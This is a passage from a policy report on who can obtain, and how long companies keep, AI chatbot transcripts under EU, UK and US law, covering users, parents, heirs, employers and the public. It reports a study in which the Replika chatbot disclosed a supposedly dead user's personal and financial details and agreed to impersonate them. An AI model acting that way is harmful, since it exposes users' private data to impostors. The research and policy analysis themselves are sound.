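The EU's member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, moved towards the Court's approach. A draft in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, would require a company to show that the person had an abusive intention. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended this kind of test in February. However, the draft gives a request intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure as an example of abuse. A company in a lawsuit might use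 that example against an opponent who asks for their own chats.

Some governments wanted to go further and let companies refuse requests they had "reasonable grounds to believe" were abusive. The presidency of the Council of the EU, which chaired the talks, opposed this in its note *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). It argued that the change would affect people's exercise of their rights, conflict with recent case law and lead to more disputes over refusals, but still put the wording forward for discussion.

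The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations with the European Parliament can start once the Parliament has settled its own position. The wording on access requests could therefore still change. Until the EU adopts the amendments, *FT v DW* and the Brillen Rottler ruling remain the guide for anyone who wants a transcript as evidence.

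### California and the rest of the United States

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents a similar right to request the specific pieces of personal information a business has collected about them, free of charge and up to twice in twelve months. The business has 45 days to respond and can extend this by another 45. Electronic copies must be portable and readily usable where technically feasible. In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that the right also covers inferences a business has drawn about a consumer, which could include some stored memories and safety scores.

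The act applies only to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data. A resident whose request goes unanswered can complain to the attorney general or the state's privacy agency, but generally can't sue. The act also exempts information that financial companies handle under federal financial privacy law. A Californian with a storm claim might therefore have to rely on the state's insurance privacy rules.

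The United States has no general federal law giving people a right of access to records held by private companies. Around twenty states have general privacy laws with some right of access, and users in the other states depend on whatever tools a company chooses to offer. The large chatbot companies offer such tools nationwide, but a company can change or withdraw them where no law requires them. A user in a state without an access law who receives an incomplete file also has no regulator to ask for a correction.

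### What companies hand over in practice

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 1,633,986 access requests from users worldwide in 2024. The company completed 1,633,452 of them "in whole or in part" and denied 534, or about one in 3,060. It usually responded in less than 72 hours, far faster than either the GDPR or California law requires. OpenAI updated the page in June 2026, but the figures still cover only 2024.

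OpenAI rarely denies access requests, but that does not mean users receive everything. It counts requests granted "in whole or in part" together, so the figures do not show how many people received their messages without the safety scores, or without some of the messages. The page also does not separate automatic downloads from requests that staff examined, though the speed and volume suggest that most were automatic. One reason OpenAI gives for denying a request is that it could not verify the account. It denied a larger share of deletion requests, about 1.7%.

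Most users will try an export button before they write a formal request. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) confirms that users can export their ChatGPT history and data from their account settings. In 2025 the export was a compressed folder containing the conversations as a readable web page and as a structured data file, which included the time of each message and the model that produced each reply. Anthropic's Claude export also supplied messages and their times as structured data. Google let Gemini users download their prompts and replies, with times, through Takeout, its download service for many of its products.

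These exports cover the visible messages and timestamps fairly well, but they don't normally include the company's system prompt or the safety classifier's scores. In a case like Raine, a downloaded file could show what ChatGPT wrote to a teenager, but not which messages the monitoring system had flagged. A formal request is the better way to ask for the scores. According to its policy, OpenAI also collects IP addresses, device details and approximate location, which could help to show who was using an account at a particular time.

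Users also have limited access to ChatGPT's temporary chats. These don't appear in the user's history, and OpenAI deletes them automatically within 30 days unless it has a safety or legal reason to keep them. A user who wants one as evidence has to request it before then, and can't rely on the export button to include it.

### When the customer has no account

The customer in the storm claim has no export button, because they have no account with the AI company and may not have one for the insurer's chat either. OpenAI's European policy excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers, such as API users. Under the GDPR, the insurer is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and the AI company is usually a processor, which acts on the insurer's instructions. The customer's right to a copy is therefore a right against the insurer, though a processor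 must help the insurer answer requests.

The customer must therefore request the transcript from the insurer they are in dispute with. If the insurer has kept no log, asking OpenAI is unlikely to help, even while OpenAI still has a copy in its abuse-monitoring logs. Companies can agree to divide responsibilities differently, so asking the insurer which companies received the data is still worthwhile.

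A company may also have trouble finding the conversation. A ChatGPT user's messages are attached to an account, whereas a website chat may have only a temporary session number. The storm claimant typed their policy number into the third message, so the insurer can search for it. Someone like Moffatt, who asked a general question before buying a ticket, may not have left a name. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can show it is unable to identify the person does not have to grant access unless the person supplies details that make identification possible. The date, the approximate time and a few remembered phrases might be enough. The deployer could avoid the problem by giving each customer a reference number or a copy of the chat when it ends.

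### The People-First Chatbot Bill

American campaigners want a right specific to chatbots. In *People-First Chatbot Bill*, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) offer model legislation that states, cities or Congress could adapt. They work for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The bill defines a chat log as what the user provides, what the chatbot generates, or any record of either.

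Under the bill, users could obtain their own logs and personal data "at any time", in a downloadable format that both people and machines can read. A company could not punish them for doing so by refusing service, raising prices or lowering quality. The bill defines a provider as anyone who creates a chatbot, distributes it or makes it available, which would include both the insurer and the AI company. This would help customers without accounts, because they could ask either company for whatever it had kept.

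The definition covers the visible messages, but it is unclear how much of the rest of the record it covers. Hidden reasoning is arguably output that the chatbot generates. A safety score could count as personal data, which the bill defines to include inferences linked to an individual. The insurer's system prompt comes from neither the user nor the chatbot, so the customer might still be unable to see an instruction that caused the wrong answer.

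The bill also would not require companies to keep transcripts for any minimum period. It sets a maximum of five years, with exceptions for legal duties. An insurer that deleted chats after a week would comply, and its customers could no longer get copies of them.

A user could sue for $5,000 per violation of the privacy section, or for actual damages if these were greater, and the court could add legal fees. Even in a dispute as small as Moffatt's, an airline that withheld the log would risk paying several times what the tribunal awarded him.

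The bill would also stop government entities from compelling a company to hand over chats without a wiretap warrant, which in the United States is harder to get than an ordinary search warrant. But it doesn't define "government entity". If the term includes courts, a company might argue that the bill bars civil court orders to produce another user's chats, like the one Judge Kahn issued for the woman who feared her former boyfriend. Legislators who adopt the text could prevent that argument by adding an explicit exception for civil discovery.

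Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version, the People-First Chatbot Act, on 9 July 2026. According to EPIC (2026), it would let users obtain and delete retained chat logs, while the model bill has no general right of deletion. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and individuals could enforce it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

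States have passed chatbot laws in the meantime, but mostly on other subjects. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states and sorts their provisions into categories such as reminders that the chatbot isn't human, age checks, responses to self-harm, and limits on advertising and training. Users' access to their own logs is not among the categories. An individual law could still contain such a right, but its absence from a list this detailed suggests that legislators have given it little attention. Zweifel-Keegan likewise found privacy provisions less common than safety provisions in state chatbot bills. For now, American users' best legal basis for getting their transcripts is usually a general privacy law like California's.

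### Objections to easier access

Making transcripts easy for users to obtain also makes them easier for impostors to steal. In 2019 James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested this kind of theft by sending requests for personal data under the GDPR to about 150 organisations in Knerr's name, with her consent. Roughly a quarter of those that held data about her released some without properly checking who was asking. A chatbot history could be far more revealing than a shopping record. Companies can reduce the risk by sending the file only to someone who has logged in and confirmed their identity a second time. This works less well for website chats without accounts, where demanding a passport would expose the customer to a new risk and might discourage honest requests.

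A login offers little protection against an abusive partner who knows the password or forces the user to hand over the phone. The partner could already scroll through the history, but an export lets them copy years of conversations in minutes and search them later for signs that the user plans to leave. Delaying the download and alerting the user's other devices would give some victims time to react, but would not help those whose partners control all their devices. Deleting sensitive chats protects those victims better, although it may destroy their evidence of the abuse.

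Security experts may also worry that a legitimately downloaded file, once off the company's servers, could sit unencrypted on a shared computer or in an e-mail account. That is a reason to let users download a single conversation instead of their whole history. A single conversation is usually all that a dispute requires, and the storm claimant needs only eight messages.

The cost objection is weak for large AI companies, since OpenAI handled about 4,500 access requests a day in 2024. It is more serious for a small deployer, which must supply the first copy free even if its employees have to search logs by hand and remove other people's details. A deployer can reduce that cost by letting customers save the chat while it is still on their screen, when nobody has to search for it or work out whose it is.

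## Can parents, heirs, employers or the public read someone else's transcripts?

A legal right of access normally belongs to the person the data is about. Parents, heirs, employers and members of the public who want to read someone else's conversations must therefore rely on other rules. Of the four, only employers can routinely get the full text.

### Parents

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act lets American parents review the personal information an online service has collected from a child under 13. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT to children that young, and no general federal law gives parents the same right over a teenager's chats. In Europe the right of access belongs to the child, and a parent usually exercises it only when the child is too young to understand the right.

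The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), or S. 4407, would go much further. Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced it in April with the Democrat Brian Schatz and two other senators. Children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account with parental controls. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account, and the company would have to offer the parent a family account. Every family account would have to give the parent "a full record of the conversations and activity" and tools for analysing it "at scale".

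The bill as introduced does not define a full record, so it is unclear whether parents would also see safety flags and stored memories. It makes no exception for sensitive subjects and does not require the company to tell a teenager when a parent reads a chat. It excludes chatbots limited to a narrow purpose such as customer service, so it would not cover the insurer's agent in the storm claim.

Another clause could give parents access to conversations that teenagers had before the law existed. When the law took effect, companies would have to close existing teenage accounts that lacked parental consent. For 90 days after the closure, either the user or a parent could request a copy of the personal data the user had submitted, which would probably include messages.

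The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version on 5 August 2026. In the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz says companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and notify the parents of those on family accounts. He also promises that parents could oversee their child's activity, but he doesn't mention the full record, so the amendments may have changed that wording. Liu (2026) writes in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that the committee's bills face uncertain prospects in the House. Like the People-First Chatbot Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it this term.

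On the same day, the committee approved a second bill that could restrict parents' access. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute (as modified again)* (2026), a draft of the Youth AI Privacy Act, would bar companies from processing what a minor types except to generate replies or to identify and address risks of harm. Companies could therefore show the messages to a parent only if doing so counted as addressing a risk. If Congress passed both bills in these forms, companies would need to know which one took precedence.

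OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent who links accounts with a teenager can change settings and block ChatGPT at certain hours but cannot read any conversations. OpenAI may alert the parent if trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or possible signs of an eating disorder, or if it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The alert briefly describes the type of concern without quoting the chat, and OpenAI's support staff cannot supply the transcript afterwards. The parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI tells the parent, and the alerts stop.

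Meta shows parents slightly more. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that parents can see the topics their children have asked about, but not the conversations. Meta had already announced that it would alert parents to chats that suggest a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide risk* (2026).

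The case for letting parents read the chats rests on the weaknesses of alerts. OpenAI warns that its notifications may not identify every concern. An alert about "a serious self-harm concern" could refer to a single bleak remark or to weeks of planning, and the parent has to decide what to do without knowing which. A parent who could read the chat would also see how the chatbot had responded. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, the bill's sponsors present parental oversight as a way to put families rather than technology companies in charge. The American Counseling Association supports the bill, which is notable because counseling depends on confidentiality, though the association may not endorse every clause.

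The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in July 2026 that the bill treats a high school senior like an elementary school pupil. It also warned that a permanent archive of teenagers' chats would attract hackers and civil litigants, and that relatives might gain access to it during family disputes. The introduced text does not require companies to keep chats permanently, so the warning about an archive depends on how companies would comply. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that a company must work out who a child's parents are and might have to collect identity documents or biometric data to do so. The bill states that it does not require government identification, but such checks are meant to keep companies from releasing transcripts to the wrong adult.

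The more serious objection is that teenagers who expect a parent to read their questions may stop asking them. This matters most for a teenager who is being abused at home, or who is pregnant or gay and afraid of the family's reaction. Some would move to a chatbot that doesn't require an account, where the consent rule for teenagers does not apply and nobody could send an alert. Alerts can also endanger a teenager whose parent is causing the harm, but they reveal far less than a full history.

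No study appears to have compared how teenagers fare under alerts and under full access. Until one does, full access is easier to justify for young children than for 16-year-olds, who have more reason to ask for help under alerts than under full access. Including the reviewer's judgment of how urgent the concern is could make an alert more useful without opening the whole history.

### Heirs

When a teenager dies, the parents become heirs instead of supervisors. The main US law is the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA), a 2015 model text that almost every state has enacted in some version. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to manage another person's affairs, such as the executor of a will.

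RUFADAA ranks the possible sources of a dead user's wishes:

1. An online tool, meaning a setting separate from the terms of service in which the user chooses who may receive their data. It overrides a contrary will, provided the user could change the choice at any time.
2. A will, trust, power of attorney or other record, if the user made no choice in such a tool or the company offered none.
3. The terms of service, if the user left no instructions at all.

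For a chatbot without an online tool, a will is therefore the best way for users to decide whether their executor can read their conversations. A will that says the executor may read the user's ChatGPT conversations overrides a standard clause in the company's terms that forbids this. The executor sends the company a written request with the death certificate, proof of appointment and the will. The company can also ask for a court finding, for example that the disclosure is reasonably necessary to administer the estate. Once it has the required documents, the company has 60 days to comply. If it doesn't, the executor can ask a court to order disclosure. The company does not have to supply anything the user deleted.

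Most people leave no such instruction, and the outcome then depends on how a court classifies a chat, which appears to be unsettled. RUFADAA protects the content of electronic communications, such as e-mails, more strongly than other digital assets. Unless the user consented or a court directs otherwise, an executor gets only a catalogue of the e-mails' addresses and dates. A similar catalogue for a chatbot would show little more than when the person had used it. But if a court treated a chat history as a stored document, like a diary kept online, the executor could normally obtain it unless the user had prohibited disclosure.

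It is plausible either way whether a chat with a chatbot counts as communication. The user sends messages and receives replies, which sounds like communication. But e-mail is protected partly because another person wrote some of it, and a chatbot has no privacy to protect. The user does, and may have told the chatbot things they would never have put in a letter.

Most states do not let minors make a valid will, so parents who want a dead teenager's chats from a company with no online tool may need a court order. RUFADAA also does not help people harmed by a user, so Suzanne Adams's estate could not have used it to get her son's chats, although his own executor could have tried.

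In Germany, by contrast, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the parents of a 15-year-old girl killed by a train could access her Facebook account, including her messages, because her contract with Facebook had passed to them. The parents wanted to find out whether she had taken her own life. The court compared the account to letters and diaries, which heirs inherit however private they are. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot account. The GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, though member states can make their own rules on this.

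van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025), in *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, examined how chatbot companies handle such data. They reviewed the privacy policies of general assistants, companion chatbots and mental health apps, and found that protection after death was lacking. Older technology companies at least had procedures for accounts. Apple lets a chosen contact download some data with an access key and a death certificate, Microsoft requires a court order or subpoena, and X will deactivate an account but not release its contents.

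The researchers also tested ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika. They set up six accounts, gave each chatbot a false name, age and credit card number for the user, and returned a day later with questions about death. In one scenario, the tester claimed that the account belonged to a friend who had died and asked for the friend's details. ChatGPT refused to disclose them or impersonate the friend. Replika disclosed personal and financial information and agreed to the impersonation. ChatGPT indicated, however, that a person with access to the account could have its history deleted without proving that the user had died.

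The test was small, and a chatbot's answer about deletion is weak evidence of what the company would do. Anyone already logged in could also read the history without asking. The main risk the test reveals is therefore that a relative with the password can erase the record before an executor or another relative knows it exists.

In December 2025 Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had no policy on what happens to a user's data after death. A year later, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a tool for leaving chats to a chosen person. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature has a different purpose, which is to alert someone to a serious concern about suicide while the user is alive. Google's Inactive Account Manager does let users choose people to receive data from their Google accounts, although users would need to check that the selection includes Gemini chats.

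A tool that lets users decide what happens to their transcripts after death should offer deletion as well as disclosure. Van Kempen and colleagues cite a survey of 1,020 Australians, most of whom wanted some control over their data after death, and a Japanese survey in which many people preferred deletion. A grieving family may want to read everything, particularly if the chats could explain the death, but the user can no longer object. Letting users choose in advance is the best protection for both them and their families.

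### Employers

RUFADAA does not apply to an employer's digital assets that a worker used in the ordinary course of business, so an executor cannot use it to demand a dead employee's work chats. The employer usually controls those chats while the employee is alive too.

An administrator's access to staff conversations depends on the product and the plan. OpenAI's Enterprise plan lets an organisation use a compliance interface to export its staff's conversations to software for investigations and legal requests. Anthropic lets the main owner of a Team or Enterprise account export members' chats. Microsoft stores prompts and replies from its workplace Copilot in the user's mailbox, where staff with the right permissions can search them with Purview, its compliance software. These tools are designed for searches and exports, so an ordinary manager can't necessarily browse a colleague's history.

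Employees can easily misjudge how private their chats are. Anthropic's incognito chats do not appear in the user's history, but according to its help pages in 2025, an organisation's exports could still include them. Under OpenAI's terms, an account opened with a work e-mail address may be moved into the employer's business account, whose administrator can then access its content. This could expose personal chats from before the employer bought a subscription, so workers who used their work address for such chats have reason to read the notice about the move.

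American law generally allows employers to monitor their own systems, especially with employees' consent, though some states require notice. New York employers must tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring and have them acknowledge the notice. The notice can be general, so an employee may sign it without realising that it covers chatbot use.

European employers need a stronger justification. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages to his brother and fiancée on an account he had opened for work. The company had banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had warned him in advance about the extent of the monitoring or that it might read his messages. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life and told national courts to examine whether the employer had legitimate reasons,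 whether less intrusive methods were available and what safeguards the worker had.

Employers have good reasons to want transcripts of work conversations. If a claims handler at an insurer pasted a customer's bank details into a chatbot, or relied on its answer to reject a valid claim, the insurer would need to know what happened and whom it affected, and might be held responsible. A worker who uses an employer's account for work can't reasonably expect the transcripts to be as private as a diary.

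But people also use workplace chatbots to ask about an illness, draft a complaint about a manager or work out whether they can afford to resign. Routine reading would give the employer information it could use against staff. It might also push them towards personal accounts, which the administrator can't search and where customers' data would be harder to trace. A search limited to a particular incident and approved by someone outside the employee's chain of command would meet the employer's main need with much less intrusion.

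### The public

Apart from court files that a judge unseals, the public's main legal route to someone else's chats is freedom-of-information law, which covers the records of public bodies. Coverage generally depends on whether the conversation concerned official business, not on which company stored it.

In March 2025 New Scientist published some of the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The magazine first asked for his whole ChatGPT history. His department refused because the history mixed personal and official use, but it released the official part after a narrower request. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant.

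The act covers information held by a public authority or by someone else on its behalf. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, thinks the act can cover official information in a private account, so a minister can't avoid a request just by using a personal ChatGPT subscription. But the department can withhold some material about how policy is made if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. It can also refuse a request that would cost too much to answer.

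American rules vary by state. Washington's Public Records Act defines a public record as any writing that relates to the conduct of government and that an agency has prepared, owned, used or retained. In 2025 journalists at the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX used the act to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. Staff had used the chatbot to draft e-mails, letters and policy documents. The finished documents alone would not have shown residents how much of the text came from ChatGPT or what staff had told it to write.

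Officials can object that a prompt is closer to thinking aloud than to a decision. If every naive question could become a headline, ministers might stop looking up terms they don't understand, such as "quantum", and be less well informed. Governments already protect some internal advice so that civil servants can be frank. That reason applies less well to the chatbot's replies, because fear of embarrassment doesn't affect what software writes. If a reply shaped a public decision, the public has a strong interest in seeing it, even when the department has grounds for withholding the minister's prompts. Logs can also contain details about residents who wrote to their city for help, which the agency may need to remove before release.

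Someone still has to separate official chats from private ones, and often only the official can see them all. In *Nissen v. Pierce County* (2015), a case about text messages on a prosecutor's private phone, Washington's Supreme Court allowed public employees to search their own devices and give a sworn statement about what they withheld. This protects their privacy, but it leaves the first decision about disclosure to the person whose conduct the records might expose. In the UK, it is a criminal offence to delete requested information to prevent its release. Using official accounts for work chats would make such deletions easier to detect and spare officials from searching their private conversations.

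## How long should transcripts be kept?

AI companies mostly choose for themselves how long to keep transcripts, and a common choice is to keep a chat for 30 days after the user deletes it. But someone may have two years or more to sue over that chat. Privacy law pushes companies to delete transcripts sooner. Other laws require companies to keep some records longer, but few of these apply to ordinary chatbots.

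### Consumer chatbots

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describe nearly the same rule. A saved chat has no fixed expiry date. When the user deletes it, it is removed from their history immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days. Google deletes chats automatically after 18 months unless the user changes the setting, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft has the same default for its consumer Copilot app, but only in versions from before an update of 18 August 2026. For the updated app, Microsoft explains how to export or delete the history but doesn't give a retention period.

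| Type of chat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot (before the update) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Until the user deletes it | No fixed limit; the user can delete it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 18 months by default |
| Deleted | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days | No period given | No period given |
| Temporary | Up to 30 days | No period given for consumers | 72 hours | No period given |
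| Used for training or improvement | De-identified copies, no limit given | De-identified copies, up to 5 years | Copies that human reviewers have seen, up to 3 years | No period given |
| Flagged for breaking the rules | Longer than usual, no limit given | Messages up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 | Up to 3 years if a person reviews it | No period given |
| Date of policy | 4 June 2026 (European privacy policy) | Undated | 26 October 2026 | Undated |

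Many of these figures are maximums. A company that keeps flagged chats for "up to" two years can delete one after a week, so a claimant can't count on finding it.

The copies that last longest are also the hardest for users to get. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and Anthropic keeps its five-year training copies in de-identified form. This protects users' privacy, but a user who asks for an old conversation by name may get nothing even though a copy exists. Christakis found that one company kept conversations for five years instead of 30 days when users agreed to training, and recommends that the retention period not depend on that choice.

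Under Anthropic's rule for flagged chats, the company may still have a chat's safety score after two years but not the messages that produced it. In a later dispute, the surviving evidence would be the company's classification of the chat. Anthropic flags chats for breaches of its usage policy, so a polite conversation in which the model gives a wrong deadline would probably not qualify for the longer period.

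Attachments can have a different retention period from the conversation. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete a file that the user saved separately, so a photograph could outlast the messages that explain why the user uploaded it.

### Chats that leave no record

In May 2026 Meta introduced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), the feature processes messages in an environment Meta cannot see into and does not save the conversation. Messages disappear from the user's side by default.

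Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at Surrey University, told the BBC that people's questions to an AI should remain private, but that WhatsApp's private chatbot mode could leave nobody accountable for the replies. In the same report, carried by MyJoyOnline, WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, says people want to discuss health, relationships and money without anyone else having access. He adds that the chatbot will err on the side of refusing requests that could be harmful. That may prevent some harm, but if the chatbot fails to refuse such a request, only a user who took a screenshot could show that it had answered.

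Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health, with strict retention limits and little access for the company's staff. People have the most to lose if these conversations are exposed, and often also if the AI gives a bad answer. A short retention period protects their privacy, but it also deletes the transcripts that could matter most if an answer causes harm.

### Business services

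The customer in the storm claim depends on two retention periods, one set by the insurer and one by its AI company. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a default of 30 days for API requests, the same as OpenAI's. Staff chat products work differently because employees want to return to old conversations. OpenAI lets ChatGPT Enterprise customers choose their retention period, with a minimum of 90 days.

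| Service | Normal period | Main exceptions | Date of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs up to 30 days | Some features store data until the customer deletes it | Undated |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Flagged messages up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 | Undated |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat | The customer can set a period of 90 days or more | 8 January 2026 for customer control; the 90-day minimum is undated |
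| Claude's business chat products | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Incognito chats up to 30 days; flagged chats as for the API | Undated |
| OpenAI zero data retention | No prompts or replies in abuse-monitoring logs | Images that may show child sexual abuse; features that need storage | Undated |
| Anthropic zero data retention | No storage after processing, by agreement | Generally unavailable for its strongest models | In force from 9 June 2026; model list of 9 November 2026 |

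Even under a zero-retention contract, OpenAI can keep flagged content and have people review it if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI also has to approve each customer for zero retention, and it can withdraw the option for particular models after giving written notice.

Anthropic has gone further by requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models since June 2026, even for many customers with zero-retention contracts. Like OpenAI, it wants to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as one of the models covered by this requirement. Eligible customers can temporarily use it with zero retention for their own internal applications,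 which would probably not include an insurer's public chat.

Anthropic chose this 30-day period to detect misuse, so it isn't based on how long people need to notice a wrong answer. The storm claimant, for example, filed on day 45.

### The legal case for deletion

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as it needs them for its stated purpose. The regulation sets no number of days, so the company has to choose a period and justify it. California's privacy law has a similar rule.

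The UK's Information Commissioner's Office accepts that an organisation may keep data to defend possible future legal claims, but expects it to delete anything that could not be relevant to one. An insurer has a good argument for keeping a chat about a storm claim until the customer can no longer sue. OpenAI would find it much harder to justify keeping everyone's recipes and homework questions in case someone sues.

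Article 17 adds the right to erasure. People can demand deletion, for example, when the company no longer needs their data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on to use the data. The company can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if someone needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. OpenAI lists dispute resolution among its reasons for keeping data longer. It also keeps a record of each erasure request, which could show that a user asked for deletion but not what the deleted chat contained.

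A company can use this exception more easily than a user can. The company's lawyers know when they expect a lawsuit, but a user who asks to delete an upsetting conversation may not yet realise that it caused any harm, and the company has little reason to question the request.

### Laws that require longer retention

The EU's AI Act requires any system it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12). The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs it controls (Article 19), and so must the deployer (Article 26(6)). Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

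These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. National Law Review reports that the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

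Most chatbots will remain outside the logging rules, because those rules apply to high-risk systems and that category depends largely on a system's intended use. It normally excludes general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, companion chatbots, and ordinary customer-service agents. The Act's high-risk insurance systems are only those that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance, so the storm agent would not count. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk. An employer that adapts a general chatbot for that purpose may take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

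Even a high-risk system's logs may not include the transcript. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a record of events relevant to risks and monitoring, but it specifies what the logs must contain only for certain biometric systems. A log could show that a hiring agent rejected an applicant at 14:02 but not include the interview behind the decision.

California requires employers to keep records for much longer. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have required them to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, along with other employment records. This covers the system's inputs and results, so it would probably include an applicant's interview with a screening chatbot. If an applicant files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is fully resolved.

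American securities firms have had a similar duty for decades. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years, and it would probably cover a customer's chat with a broker's AI agent. Both rules apply before anyone complains, which makes sense in these fields because a rejected applicant often never learns the reason, and an investor may take years to notice bad advice.

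### A request in month nine

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together, and the user takes them and falls ill. Ten days later the user deletes the chat, and the company erases its copy 30 days after that. When a lawyer asks for the transcript in month nine, the company no longer has it. The user has two years from the injury to sue, the usual limit for personal injury in California, but the company had the chat for only the first 40 of those 730 days.

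The user has another 460 days to sue but may have no proof of the chatbot's reply. The table shows how different choices would have changed the result.

| What changes | What the lawyer could get in month nine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user saves a copy before day 10 | The visible messages | No safety flags or hidden instructions, and the company may dispute the copy |
| The user complains on day 20 and the company suspends deletion | The chat and any other layers the company still has | A complaint after day 40 comes too late |
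| The user never deletes the chat | The chat, under the normal rules for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | Gemini's 18-month default ends six months before the time to sue |
| The company keeps every chat for six months from day 0 | Nothing | The record expires about three months before the request |
| The company keeps deleted chats for two years | The full record, if it logged every layer | Everyone else's deleted chats also remain on file |

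The simplest solution is for users to keep their own copy, but that means saving a conversation they want to forget. When a user presses delete, the company could offer a download and explain how to ask for a hold, which is an instruction to suspend deletion. OpenAI's support staff cannot restore a deleted chat, but between days 10 and 40 a formal access request or a lawyer's letter might still work while a copy exists.

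A hold preserves more than a download if it covers the safety flags and tool calls as well as the messages. The complaint has to reach someone who can stop the deletion. If the user writes to a general support address and a clerk treats the message as a medical question, the automatic process may still erase the chat. A court can suspend deletion for far more users, as one did with OpenAI in 2025, but normally only after somebody has sued.

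Deleting the chat could also hurt the user in court. Both sides have a duty to preserve evidence, so a user who already planned to sue on day 10 could face sanctions for deleting it, though one who was only tidying their history probably would not. The company could also attribute the missing record to the user's request, which would make it harder for the user to ask a judge to assume that the chat was unfavourable to the company.

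### Short by default, longer after a complaint

Tiered retention is meant to reduce the conflict by keeping most chats briefly and a few for much longer. The longer period begins when someone complains, reports an incident or threatens legal action, and it ends when the dispute is over or the deadline to sue has passed. Most users then give up little privacy for the sake of a few disputes. Both periods would usually fit under the five-year cap in the People-First model bill.

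The weakness of a 30-day limit is that people often complain later than that. Jake Moffatt sent Air Canada his screenshot about three months after the chat, and Suzanne Adams's estate sued OpenAI four months after her death. A 30-day limit would have expired in both cases, but a six-month limit would not. In both cases, though, somebody had enough evidence to begin. People who discovered the harm after the transcript was gone may never have sued, so delays are probably longer than the known cases suggest. No study appears to have measured how long people usually take to complain about a chatbot's answer. AI companies could work this out from the complaints they receive, and the result would be a better basis for a retention period than the present 30 days.

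Choosing how long to keep transcripts is harder when the user is a child. California normally pauses the time limit for personal injury lawsuits until a child turns 18, so someone injured at 13 may be able to sue until they are 20. Keeping every child's chats for seven years would preserve evidence for such a lawsuit but would also create the kind of archive that critics of the CHATBOT Act fear.

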